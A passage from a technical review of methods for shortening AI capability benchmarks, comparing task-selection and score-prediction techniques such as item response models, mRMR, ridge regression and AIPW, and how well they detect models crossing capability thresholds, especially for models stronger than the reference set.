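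Suppose a benchmark has four tasks of difficulty 0, two with discrimination a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. A model that passes only the first two gets an ability estimate of θ = 0.86, and a model that passes only the other two gets θ = −0.86. A cut at θ = 0 therefore places one model above the threshold and the other below it, although each passed two tasks. For a fixed set of tasks, the estimate depends on a model's results only through the sum of the a values of the tasks it passed. Difficulty isn't part of that sum, so passing a very hard task raises the estimate no more than passing an easy one with the same a. Whether a model clears a cut on θ thus depends heavily on the fitted values of a.

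### Selecting tasks for regression

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary regression. Each reference model is a data point, its results on the kept tasks are the predictors, and its full score is the quantity to predict. They choose tasks with a standard technique called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A task's relevance is its mutual information with the full score, and its redundancy is its average mutual information with the tasks already kept. The evaluator starts with the most relevant task and then repeatedly adds the task with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.

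For example, suppose eight reference models are numbered from weakest to strongest, and the evaluator has already kept task P, which models 5 to 8 pass. The same four models pass task Q, while models 4, 6, 7 and 8 pass task R. Q has one bit of mutual information with P, and R has about 0.19. If Q has a relevance of 0.6 bits and R has 0.4, the ratio of relevance to mutual information is 0.6 for Q and 2.1 for R. The evaluator therefore adds R, although Q would be the better predictor on its own.

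A task that every model solves, or that no model solves, has no mutual information with anything because its result never varies. An evaluator using this procedure therefore has no reason to keep the tasks that the 0% and 100% filter drops. Bowyer and colleagues found that in practice the procedure favours tasks of medium difficulty, much like Ndzomga's 30–70% band.

The prediction rule is ridge regression. The estimated full score is

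w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The weights w₁ to wₙ minimise the squared prediction errors on the reference models plus a penalty on the squares of those weights. The penalty is necessary because there are often more kept tasks than reference models. With 30 models and 100 kept tasks, many different sets of weights would fit the reference scores perfectly, and most would predict new models badly.

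Bowyer and colleagues got better results with kernel ridge regression, a version that also considers pairs of tasks. Passing both tasks in a pair may be more informative about a model than the two passes considered separately. For each reference model, the method computes (k + 1)², where k is the number of kept tasks that both the reference model and the new model pass. It then combines these values using fitted weights. Including groups of three or four tasks made predictions worse, probably because of overfitting.

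With ridge regression and positive weights, a model that passes every kept task gets the highest possible estimate. In the 100-task example, that maximum would be near 70, because the regression is fitted to reference models that all failed the 30 unsolved tasks. As with the simple filter, no estimate could reach the cutoff of 75.

### Random samples with regression

In the simplest fitted method, the evaluator draws n tasks at random and fits a ridge regression that predicts the full score from the results on those tasks. Only the regression is optimised, for squared prediction error. It can correct for an unlucky draw. If the sample contains too many hard tasks, the reference models score too low on it, just as a new model would, and the fitted constant makes up the difference.

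A more thorough version draws 10,000 random subsets, fits a regression for each one on three quarters of the reference models, and keeps the subset with the smallest average error on the remaining quarter. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed both versions in 2025 as strong baselines that more elaborate methods should beat.

### Results on models similar to the reference models

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on seven question-answering benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results for 448 models, and on six from another leaderboard with about 80 models. The table shows results for the first seven benchmarks when the methods used 30 reference models and 10% of the tasks. The reference models covered the whole range of scores, and the remaining models were the test set. Errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks and over five random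 splits of the models.

| Task selection and prediction rule | Error | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| mRMR, ridge regression | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.35 | 0.80 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| One random sample, plain average | 3.54 | 0.77 |
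| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.88 | 0.74 |

The older methods no longer compare well with the alternatives. Anchor points predicted full scores less accurately than the plain average of a random sample. The error of tinyBenchmarks was about a fifth larger than that of the best regression method. Metabench needs many reference models for a good fit and tended to do poorly with as few as were used here.

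Much of the older methods' weakness was in the prediction stage, since both anchor points and tinyBenchmarks improved when Bowyer and colleagues kept the tasks these methods selected but predicted with kernel ridge regression. The gap between random subsets and mRMR is also modest. An evaluator with results from 30 similar models can get most of the benefit by searching through enough random subsets and fitting a regression.

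mRMR's advantage depends on having enough reference models. With 15, the smallest number tested on these benchmarks, mRMR had trouble identifying the informative tasks, and tinyBenchmarks gave lower errors because it selects tasks from across the whole benchmark. This fits Ndzomga's finding, mostly from small groups of agents, that a step-by-step search for the most predictive tasks did worse than the 30–70% band.

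To simulate models from a new developer, Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models, and chose the tasks using only the other families. On the six benchmarks with enough data, the error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points, and τ fell from 0.81 to 0.80. The error of tinyBenchmarks rose more, from 2.33 to 2.61. Reference results from other companies are therefore a reasonable basis for a short test of models within the range of strength already covered. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their subsets on models much stronger or weaker than the reference models.

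Clustering did better in a test where task difficulty shifted. On four programming benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues chose tasks using results from one attempt per task, then predicted scores when a model could make up to 64 attempts and needed only one success. Extra attempts make every task easier, so a task of medium difficulty may become easy. Anchor-point tasks, which are selected by clustering, were clearly the best choice when combined with ridge regression if the evaluator kept 10% or 15% of the tasks. A subset that represents all difficulties may be more likely to still contain useful tasks after such a shift than one concentrated in the middle.

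### Short benchmarks for agents

These figures come from leaderboard questions, which are cheap to run. Evaluators need the savings most on agent tasks, which have fewer reference models and noisier results.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shortened four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Like anchor points, the method describes each task by the agents' results on it. It then looks for the subset with the smallest energy distance from the full benchmark. This distance is small when the kept tasks are close, on average, to all the benchmark's tasks but far from one another, so they represent the benchmark without duplicating each other. The search starts from 100 subsets and swaps one task at a time whenever a swap reduces the distance.

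To choose the number of tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time, selected tasks using the other agents' results and estimated the missing agent's score. They took the smallest number for which the rank correlation with the full results was at least 0.95 and would remain so with one task more or fewer.

| Benchmark | Full benchmark | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 |
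| OSWorld2 | 63 | 52 |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 |

The 50-task version cut evaluation time on OSWorld by about 85%, but OSWorld2 could lose only 11 of its 63 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues set the sizes to reach correlations of 0.95, so those correlations are expected. They also chose energy distance after several rounds of comparing methods by the same leave-one-out check, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

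Even a perfectly representative set of 50 tasks is coarse for a threshold decision, because each task is worth two percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 90.8% on the short OSWorld over five repeats, with a spread of 1.8 points. If the threshold were 90% and scores were normally distributed around that average, about a third of single runs would fall below it.

At Microsoft, one full evaluation of the company's Excel agent with a new frontier model took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, used logs of past evaluations to choose a smaller set of tasks. They added tasks one at a time, looking for the one that most improved a regularised regression's prediction of full scores. Choosing tasks only for prediction could concentrate the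 subset in a few kinds of work and leave whole categories untested, so when several candidates predicted almost equally well, they picked the one that added the most variety according to a classification of spreadsheet tasks.

This rule, which favors variety among the kept tasks, reduced accuracy only slightly, and it often improved predictions for agent configurations that weren't used in the selection. It helped most when the data were noisy and few tasks were kept. Searching for the most predictive tasks overfits to chance patterns in the reference results, and a preference for variety limits this. Variety also matters for dangerous capabilities, since a new model may first show one in a category that the most predictive tasks don't cover. But Vasilescu and colleagues report that subsets chosen using a short period of recent results predicted poorly for much later configurations.

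### Three fixed tests of 25 tasks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response models to build fixed short tests from eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how AI models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests or answer truthfully, so "ability" here means a tendency to behave in ways that score well.

Before choosing any tasks, they checked how many different things the eight benchmarks measured. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately and looked for common factors behind the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and built a 25-task test for each from tasks that are informative across the range of the reference models. Together the three tests contain under 2% of the benchmarks' tasks.

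To evaluate the tests, they randomly split the models 20 times. Each time, they used three quarters of the models to fit the item response model and choose the tasks, and the remaining quarter to check the predictions. They compared each test with 100 random sets of tasks of the same size, drawn from the benchmarks in the same proportions. They used the same regression to predict full scores from the random sets, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing tasks by their item statistics. Errors in the table are on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

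| Test | Error, chosen tasks | Error, random tasks | ρ, chosen tasks | ρ, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The gain from selecting tasks with fitted models is clear for refusal strictness and hardly visible for contextual harm. It also depends on test length. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted a combined score for the whole suite, a fixed test did better than random tasks at lengths of 10 to 50 tasks, but random tasks did better in longer tests. An evaluator who can run a hundred tasks may gain nothing from item statistics, and would have fewer assumptions to defend without them.

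A separate test for each benchmark also worked better than one pooled test. When a single test with the same number of tasks had to cover all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. An evaluator who uses one short test to check thresholds for several unrelated capabilities should expect a similar loss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that their results don't show whether the same tasks will stay informative for future models.

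### Why few reference models make item statistics unstable

Human exams have thousands of test-takers for each question, but AI benchmarks often have more tasks than models, sometimes far more. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted item statistics for 41,871 tasks from the results of 12 models, so each task's discrimination and difficulty were estimated from twelve passes or failures.

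Suppose ten reference models have known abilities spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and the five strongest pass a task while the five weakest fail it. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimate of the slope a grows without limit. If the fifth and sixth models swap results, the best-fitting value of a is about 3.9. If the fourth and seventh swap instead, it is about 2.0. Peak information (a²/4) is 3.8 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Agents' results vary between attempts, so a rerun could produce such a swap. The difficulty estimate is also unbounded for tasks that every model passes or every model fails.

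Keeping the tasks with the highest estimated discrimination makes the problem worse, because it selects tasks whose estimates are too high by chance along with those that really do discriminate well. The more tasks an evaluator has to choose from, the more overestimated ones are selected.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well estimates of task discrimination hold up across different sets of AI models. They randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter statistical model to each half. They then took the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten splits. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, only 28% remained, although each half contained nearly a hundred models. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, 38% remained.

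They then added priors, assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards typical values. Retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, partly because the priors lowered the inflated estimates in the first half, leaving less to lose in the second. The estimates had become more realistic, but the evaluator might still choose a different set of 25 tasks from each half. For tasks with no passes, a prior makes the fitted difficulty finite but also largely determines its value.

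In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated pass matrices from three common item response models, using task statistics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Because they knew the true values behind each matrix, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered them across 18,000 combinations of conditions.

Jiang and colleagues tested tools for fitting item response models, using only data generated from such models. The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster tools gave unreliable task statistics and rankings when there were few AI systems or when the systems' abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities in real groups of AI systems are often not normally distributed, since the groups can contain clusters of weak and strong systems with few in between. Because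 the data were simulated, the tools' failures cannot be due to real AI systems behaving in ways that item response theory does not allow.

Models with more abilities need even more data to fit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports fits with two and three abilities on 14 smaller benchmarks. R̂, a diagnostic that compares separate runs of the fitting algorithm, should be very close to 1 when the runs agree. Its largest value was between 1.09 and 2.24 in 26 of the 28 fits, so the difficulty estimates were not stable enough to use. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the abilities in these models can often be swapped or rotated without changing any prediction. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that tinyBenchmarks usually worked best with a single ability.

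Errors in the estimated discrimination, *a*, can also change a verdict directly. In the four-task example, one model is above the cut and the other below it only because two of the tasks have four times the discrimination of the other two. If that difference in discrimination arose only from the particular reference group used, the two models should have received the same verdict.

### None of the objectives counts missed crossings

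These methods select tasks without taking the threshold into account. K-means minimises distances between columns of results, and an item response fit maximises the probability of the pass matrix. Metabench maximises information across the reference models' abilities, mRMR maximises the ratio of relevance to redundancy, and regression minimises squared error. The studies then judge success by errors and rank correlations, which also ignore the threshold. A method can therefore improve on all of these measures while missing more crossings.

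Suppose the threshold is 75% and a model's true score is 76%. Three short benchmarks each predict full scores with a root-mean-square error of about 1.9 points, roughly the best figure Bowyer and colleagues report. The first has errors centred on zero, and the evaluator misses the crossing about 30% of the time. The second overestimates models of this strength by 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the evaluator misses the crossing about 2% of the time. The third underestimates them by 1.5 points on average, with the same standard deviation, and the miss rate is about 66%.

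Bowyer and colleagues found that their best method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, a common result of fitting a regression to noisy data. When a threshold is near the top of the reference models' range, such a method will tend to place a model that has just crossed the threshold below it.

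## How short benchmarks perform on stronger models

Underestimating the strongest models is a small flaw when new models are within the range of the reference models, where the best method's typical error is about two points. But a new frontier model often falls outside that range. Several studies have tested this case by building short benchmarks from weaker models and using them on stronger ones.

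### Weak reference models, strong new models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a few tasks. The 19 benchmarks ranged from exam questions to ImageNet, which tests models on classifying 50,000 photographs, and each had results from more than 80 models.

To test the methods on similar models, they picked three quarters of the models at random as reference models and estimated the scores of the rest. To test them on stronger models, they ranked the models by full score, used the bottom half as reference models and estimated the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true full scores, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

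| Method | Similar models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response model only | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Tasks and regression weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
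| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components, filling in missing results | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso regression (most task weights set to zero) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

Searching through 10,000 random subsets was the best method for models similar to the reference models. On stronger models, it had almost three times the error of a plain average, and it did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. The plain average was about as accurate on stronger models as on similar ones, since it uses nothing learned from the reference models.

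The error on stronger models depends mostly on the prediction rule. With randomly drawn tasks, the error was 4.6 points for a plain average and 13.6 for a ridge regression. With anchor points, it was 5.6 for the weighted average and 13.4 for a regression. Going from 50 tasks to 200 more than halved the error of the plain average, but the ridge regression was still off by 11 points.

Doubling the size of a random sample is a strong alternative to any of these methods. For stronger models, the plain average of 100 tasks had an error of 3.1 points, lower than that of every method with 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that this also holds for similar models, but their average results don't support that claim. For those models, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 tasks, compared with 2.7 for the best regression with 50.

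### Predicting every task and correcting the result

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The evaluator runs the new model on n of the N tasks, drawn at random. A ridge regression then predicts the new model's result on a task from the reference models' results on the same task. Each sampled task is one data point, so the regression learns which reference models the new model resembles. It does not have to assume that full scores depend on the kept tasks in the same way for strong and weak models.

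The evaluator applies the regression to all N tasks and corrects the average prediction by the average error on the tasks that the model actually ran:

estimated full score = ḡ(all) + [s̄(sample) − ḡ(sample)]

Here ḡ is the average prediction, over all tasks or over the sample, and s̄(sample) is the share of sampled tasks that the model passed. Zhang and colleagues write the same quantity as

s̄(sample) + ((N − n)/N) × [ḡ(rest) − ḡ(sample)]

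where "rest" means the tasks that the model did not run. In this form the estimate is the plain average, adjusted for whether the sample looks easier or harder than the remaining tasks.

Suppose a new model runs 20 tasks of a 100-task benchmark and passes 16, or 80%. Its predicted pass rate is 74% on those 20 tasks and 70% on all 100. The estimate for the full benchmark is 70 + (80 − 74), or 76%. This is four points below its score on the sample because the sample seems to be four points easier than the full benchmark.

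If the predictions are worthless, for example the same number for every task, ḡ(all) and ḡ(sample) cancel and leave the plain average. AIPW is consistent, meaning its estimate approaches the true score as the sample grows, however poor the predictions are. Good predictions make the estimate less noisy. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results on individual tasks, AIPW removes up to ρ²/(1 + n/N) of the plain average's variance. With a correlation of 0.5 and a small sample from a large benchmark, it removes up to about a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical error by up to about 13%. For stronger models, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reduction of 12.6% with 50 tasks and only 2.3% with 200.

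The random sample also has to include tasks that no reference model solved. In the 100-task example from earlier sections, 30 tasks were unsolved, so a sample of 20 contains six of them on average. The reference results for all 30 are identical, so the regression makes the same prediction for each, and the new model's results on the sampled ones help set that prediction.

AIPW avoids a large systematic error but is not precise. If its errors were normally distributed around zero, an average absolute error of 4.0 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about five points, which is too large to reliably detect that a model two points above the threshold has crossed it.

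### The same test with 30 reference models

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test on the seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They drew 30 reference models from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50% of the ranking, kept 10% of the tasks, and tested only on models in the top 30%. The table compares the results with those for reference models drawn from the whole range. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points.

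| Method | Error, whole range | Error, bottom 70% | Error, bottom 50% | τ, whole range | τ, bottom 70% | τ, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| mRMR, ridge regression | 2.22 | 9.14 | 12.17 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 8.51 | 11.18 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
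| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.48 | 8.35 | 11.32 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

AIPW did best on stronger models, although its 95% confidence intervals overlap those of the plain average. When the reference models came from the bottom 70%, the test models started where the reference range ended, but the error of the method that was best within that range still more than quadrupled.

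Rankings also became less accurate. With reference models from the bottom 50%, mRMR with kernel ridge regression ordered about 75% of model pairs correctly, down from 92%. This drop isn't simply because the top models are harder to rank, since τ for the plain average hardly changed. So although short benchmarks were earlier found to preserve rankings better than scores, a fitted method's rankings can still become less accurate when new models are stronger than the reference models.

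In Zhang and colleagues' test, the weighted average of anchor points was fairly close in accuracy to a random sample, but in Bowyer and colleagues' test its error was about three times the random sample's. This may be partly because Bowyer and colleagues had only 30 weak models from which to form the clusters. In both studies, tinyBenchmarks was only slightly less accurate than a random sample. Its item response model can assign a strong model a higher ability than any reference model, which raises the strong model's predicted chance of passing the hardest tasks.

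Bowyer and colleagues' figures also suggest that, with reference models from the bottom 50%, most estimates from mRMR with kernel ridge regression are wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Their mean absolute error is 93% of their root-mean-square error (10.54 against 11.36), compared with about 80% for errors normally distributed around zero. For AIPW, the ratio is 81% (2.89 against 3.57).

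Such a shift is much worse than scatter for a threshold decision. If all the errors of the mRMR method are underestimates, as its behaviour at the top of the reference range would suggest, they would average 10.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. For a model five points above the cut, an evaluator using mRMR would then miss the crossing about 90% of the time, compared with about 8% using AIPW.

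### Why the fitted relations stop holding

Regression itself causes part of the shift. Suppose the reference models' full scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and a model's score on the kept tasks differs from its full score by a standard deviation of seven points. A very high score on the kept tasks is then partly luck, so the most accurate linear rule for models from this group multiplies a model's distance from the average by 100/(100 + 49), or 67%. If a new model scores 70% on both the kept tasks and the full benchmark, the rule predicts a full score of 40 + 0.67 × 30, or about 60%. The correction for luck that makes the rule accurate for weak models therefore underestimates the strong model's score by about ten points.

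This effect should nearly disappear with more tasks. Four times as many tasks would halve the seven-point deviation and reduce the error in the example to about three points. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the ridge regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1, so something else must cause most of that error.

A likely cause is that the same task relates to the full score differently for weak and strong models. Weak models that answer a hard multiple-choice question correctly have mostly guessed, so their results on it are unrelated to their full scores, and the regression gives the question almost no weight. Strong models can answer such questions without guessing, and they gain their extra points on them. The regression gives the most weight to questions that separated the better weak models from the worse ones, and strong models may pass nearly all of those.

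A change in training methods can break the relations between task scores that a short benchmark relies on, making its predictions too high or too low. Suppose half of a benchmark is mathematics and half is general knowledge, and each reference model is equally good at both. An evaluator could keep only the mathematics tasks and still predict full scores well. A developer then trains a model intensively on mathematics, and it scores 90% on that half but only 50% on the other. Its full score is 70%, but the short benchmark gives 90%, which is a false alarm if the threshold is between 70% and 90%. If the training had improved only general knowledge, the short benchmark could have missed a crossing.

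Zhang and colleagues tested how errors depend on the similarity between a new model and the reference models. For two models, similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement is the share of tasks on which both models pass or both fail, and expected agreement is what their scores would produce by chance. Errors tended to be larger for dissimilar models with almost every method except the plain average. For ridge regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

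AIPW also depends on similarity to the reference models, because its predictions come from them. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 tasks had a lower average error than a plain average of 100 tasks, but a higher error for the models least similar to the reference models. An evaluator who expects an unusual model may therefore do better with a larger random sample.

This measure mixes differences in strength with differences in kind. Suppose one model passes 80% of the tasks and another passes 50%, and the stronger one passes everything the weaker one does. They agree on 70% of the tasks, and chance agreement is 50%, so their similarity is only 0.4, even though they differ only in strength. Bowyer and colleagues' results help separate the two. Their best method lost almost no accuracy on held-out model families within the range of strength already covered, but its error rose by several points on stronger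 models. Strength therefore seems to matter more than which company made the model, at least on these question-answering benchmarks.

### Splitting models by release date

In both of these tests, "stronger" means higher on an existing leaderboard. Leaderboards contain many models of the same generation, so the top 30% may have been trained in much the same way as the bottom half, and a real successor could differ more. But the score gap between the two groups may be larger than the gap between one frontier model and the next. Splitting models by release date avoids having to guess which effect is larger. Ndzomga's time-ordered test did this for agent tasks but did not test verdicts at a cut. Two other studies split models by date to test whether a few whole benchmarks could predict a model's scores on the others.

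Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they predicted benchmark scores using only the scores of earlier models and a few of the model's own. The median error was 9.2 points when they used one of the model's own scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

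Those figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 recorded scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are zero. The median error across all 30 is then about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores the method predicted.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, chose benchmarks using models from before a cutoff date and predicted the scores of later models. One selection method, facility location, looks for a set in which every benchmark left out is strongly correlated with at least one benchmark kept. With five benchmarks kept, it predicted later models' scores best on two collections of scores and was close to the best on a third. Choosing benchmarks by mutual information did worse on all three. However, on a fourth collection, where new models scored far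 above old ones, a method that considers the kept benchmarks jointly was significantly better at the two latest cutoffs.

Smola measured accuracy by R², using the old models' average as the baseline, so a method can score well partly by capturing the new models' overall improvement. On text-embedding models, one simple method led by this measure, but its lead disappeared when Smola used the new models' own average as the baseline. Smola had only one split for each setting and did not establish how quickly a selection goes out of date.

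These results suggest that a few benchmark scores may be enough to predict a model's general profile. They are weak evidence about short benchmarks, because the score on a whole benchmark averages over many tasks and probably correlates with other scores more consistently than the result on any single task does.

### A test with a frozen selection date

A more direct test would work as follows. An evaluator picks a date and builds a short benchmark using only models released before it. The evaluator also fixes the cut on the full benchmark and the rule for converting short scores, and publishes everything before seeing any later results. Every later model then runs both versions, with the same scaffold, token limit and number of attempts. The full benchmark supplies the correct verdict, and the evaluator records three results:

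- missed crossings, as a share of the models at or above the cut on the full benchmark
- false alarms, as a share of the models below it
- the delay between the release of the first model that crosses on the full benchmark and the release of the first one that the short benchmark correctly reports as having crossed

Here is an invented example with a cut of 75% and two short benchmarks, A and B.

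| Later model | Months after the date | Full score | Estimate from A | Estimate from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| 2 | 3 | 72% | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 77% | 71% | 83% |
| 4 | 6 | 80% | 73% | 87% |
| 5 | 9 | 84% | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 11 | 88% | 78% | 98% |

Both short benchmarks rank the six models perfectly and have an average error of six points. But an evaluator using A misses two of the four crossings and detects the first one five months late, while an evaluator using B misses none and raises one false alarm, a month before the first real crossing. Rank correlation and average error don't account for the cut or for time, so they can't show how long a developer would have gone without the required safeguards.

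The results above from Zhang and colleagues, Bowyer and colleagues, Smola, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos are errors, correlations and R² values. None of them measures missed crossings, false alarms or delays in detecting a crossing. Researchers could do part of this measurement without new runs wherever a leaderboard has kept release dates and the result of every task.

The full benchmark's verdict is itself noisy for a model near the threshold, so the evaluator should run the full benchmark at least twice and count how often the verdicts disagree. No short version can be expected to agree with the full benchmark more often than two full runs agree with each other. The evaluator should also compare the short benchmark with a random sample that costs as much to run, because such samples were so hard to beat on stronger models.

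The main practical obstacle is that there are few crossings to test on. One benchmark with one cut may produce only a few a year. The bound for tasks with no passes applies here too, so ten crossings without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. Evaluators would have to pool crossings from many benchmarks, cuts and starting dates. However, when one model crosses several neighbouring cuts on one benchmark, those crossings provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

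## Selecting tasks near the threshold

None of the methods described so far uses the cut when choosing tasks. Psychometricians who design tests to sort people into two groups often pick the questions that measure best at the cut and accept that the test will measure poorly elsewhere. In a guide to computerised classification tests, Thompson calls this cutscore-based selection and distinguishes it from estimate-based selection, which matches questions to the ability estimated so far. An evaluator can use cutscore-based selection on a benchmark once an item response model has been fitted to it.

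### Information at the cut

The evaluator first needs to express the cut as a value of ability, θ. If the cut is a score on the full benchmark, the evaluator can convert it using the fitted model. The expected number of passes at a given θ is the sum of the probabilities of passing each task, so the evaluator looks for the θ at which this sum equals the cut.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks with difficulty −2, 30 medium tasks with difficulty 0 and 30 hard tasks with difficulty 2. All have discrimination 1.5, and the cut is 75 passes. A model at θ = 1.4 would pass, on average, 39.8 easy tasks, 26.7 medium ones and 8.7 hard ones, or 75.2 in total, so the cut corresponds to θ of about 1.4. The evaluator then calculates each task's information, a²P(1 − P), at that θ. The table compares these values with each task's information at θ = 0, where an average reference model falls.

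| Tasks | Chance of passing at the cut | Information at the cut | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 89% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Hard | 29% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Finally, the evaluator adds tasks, starting with the most informative at the cut, until the standard error is small enough. The standard error is 1/√(total information), so 24 hard tasks with total information of 11.1 reduce it to 0.30. Selecting tasks for information about the average reference model would favor medium tasks, and even all 30 of those leave a standard error of 0.39 at the cut. The 24 hard tasks measure the average reference model poorly, with a standard error of 0.64. Metabench compromises by spreading its tasks over the reference models' whole range, which leaves only a few near any one cut.

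A task with a = 1.5 whose difficulty equals the cut has information 1.5²/4 = 0.5625 at the cut, so 20 such tasks give a total of 11.25 and a standard error of 0.30. A model at the cut passes 95% of tasks that are two units easier. Each of these easier tasks has information of only 0.10 at the cut, so the evaluator would need 111 of them to get the same standard error. These figures assume that the evaluator knows how difficult the hard tasks are, but the evaluator cannot estimate the difficulty of unsolved tasks from the pass matrix.

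A test measures ability most precisely where each result is least predictable. For a model at the cut, the number of passes on 20 tasks it is equally likely to pass or fail has a standard deviation of 2.2. On 20 tasks that are two units easier, the standard deviation is only about 1.0. However, the expected number of passes rises by 7.5 per unit of ability on the first set and by 1.4 on the second. Dividing the standard deviations by these slopes gives standard errors in ability of 0.30 and 0.70. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* found the same contrast in 32 exams at three Swiss medical schools. Precision was lowest in the middle of the scale under classical test theory, which works with raw scores, and highest there under item response theory. An evaluator who reports precision at a cut should therefore say which scale it refers to.

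### The test information curve

Plotting total information against ability gives the test information curve. It shows how precisely a set of tasks would measure ability at any threshold, before anyone runs a new model on them.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson calculated this curve in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset* for 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using the answers of 29 language models. The curve peaks at θ = −0.35, and the middle 80% of the models are near that point, between −1.14 and −0.26. Information drops substantially above 0, where the strongest models are, so the questions are least precise for the models that matter most to a threshold beyond current capabilities. Part of the drop comes from the data preparation, because Sharma and colleagues had to remove the 85 questions that all 29 language models failed before they could fit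 their statistical model. Some of those questions may be faulty, but any sound ones would add information mainly at the top of the scale. The height of the curve is also uncertain because each question has only 29 answers.

The tasks do not have to match the cut exactly. With a = 1.5, a task keeps 87% of its peak information half a unit from the cut, 60% at one unit, and 18% at two units. In *On the consistency of individual classification using short scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) spread the difficulties of a 20-item test evenly from one unit below the cut to one unit above. The share of people above the cut whom the test classified reliably fell only from 70% to 67%.

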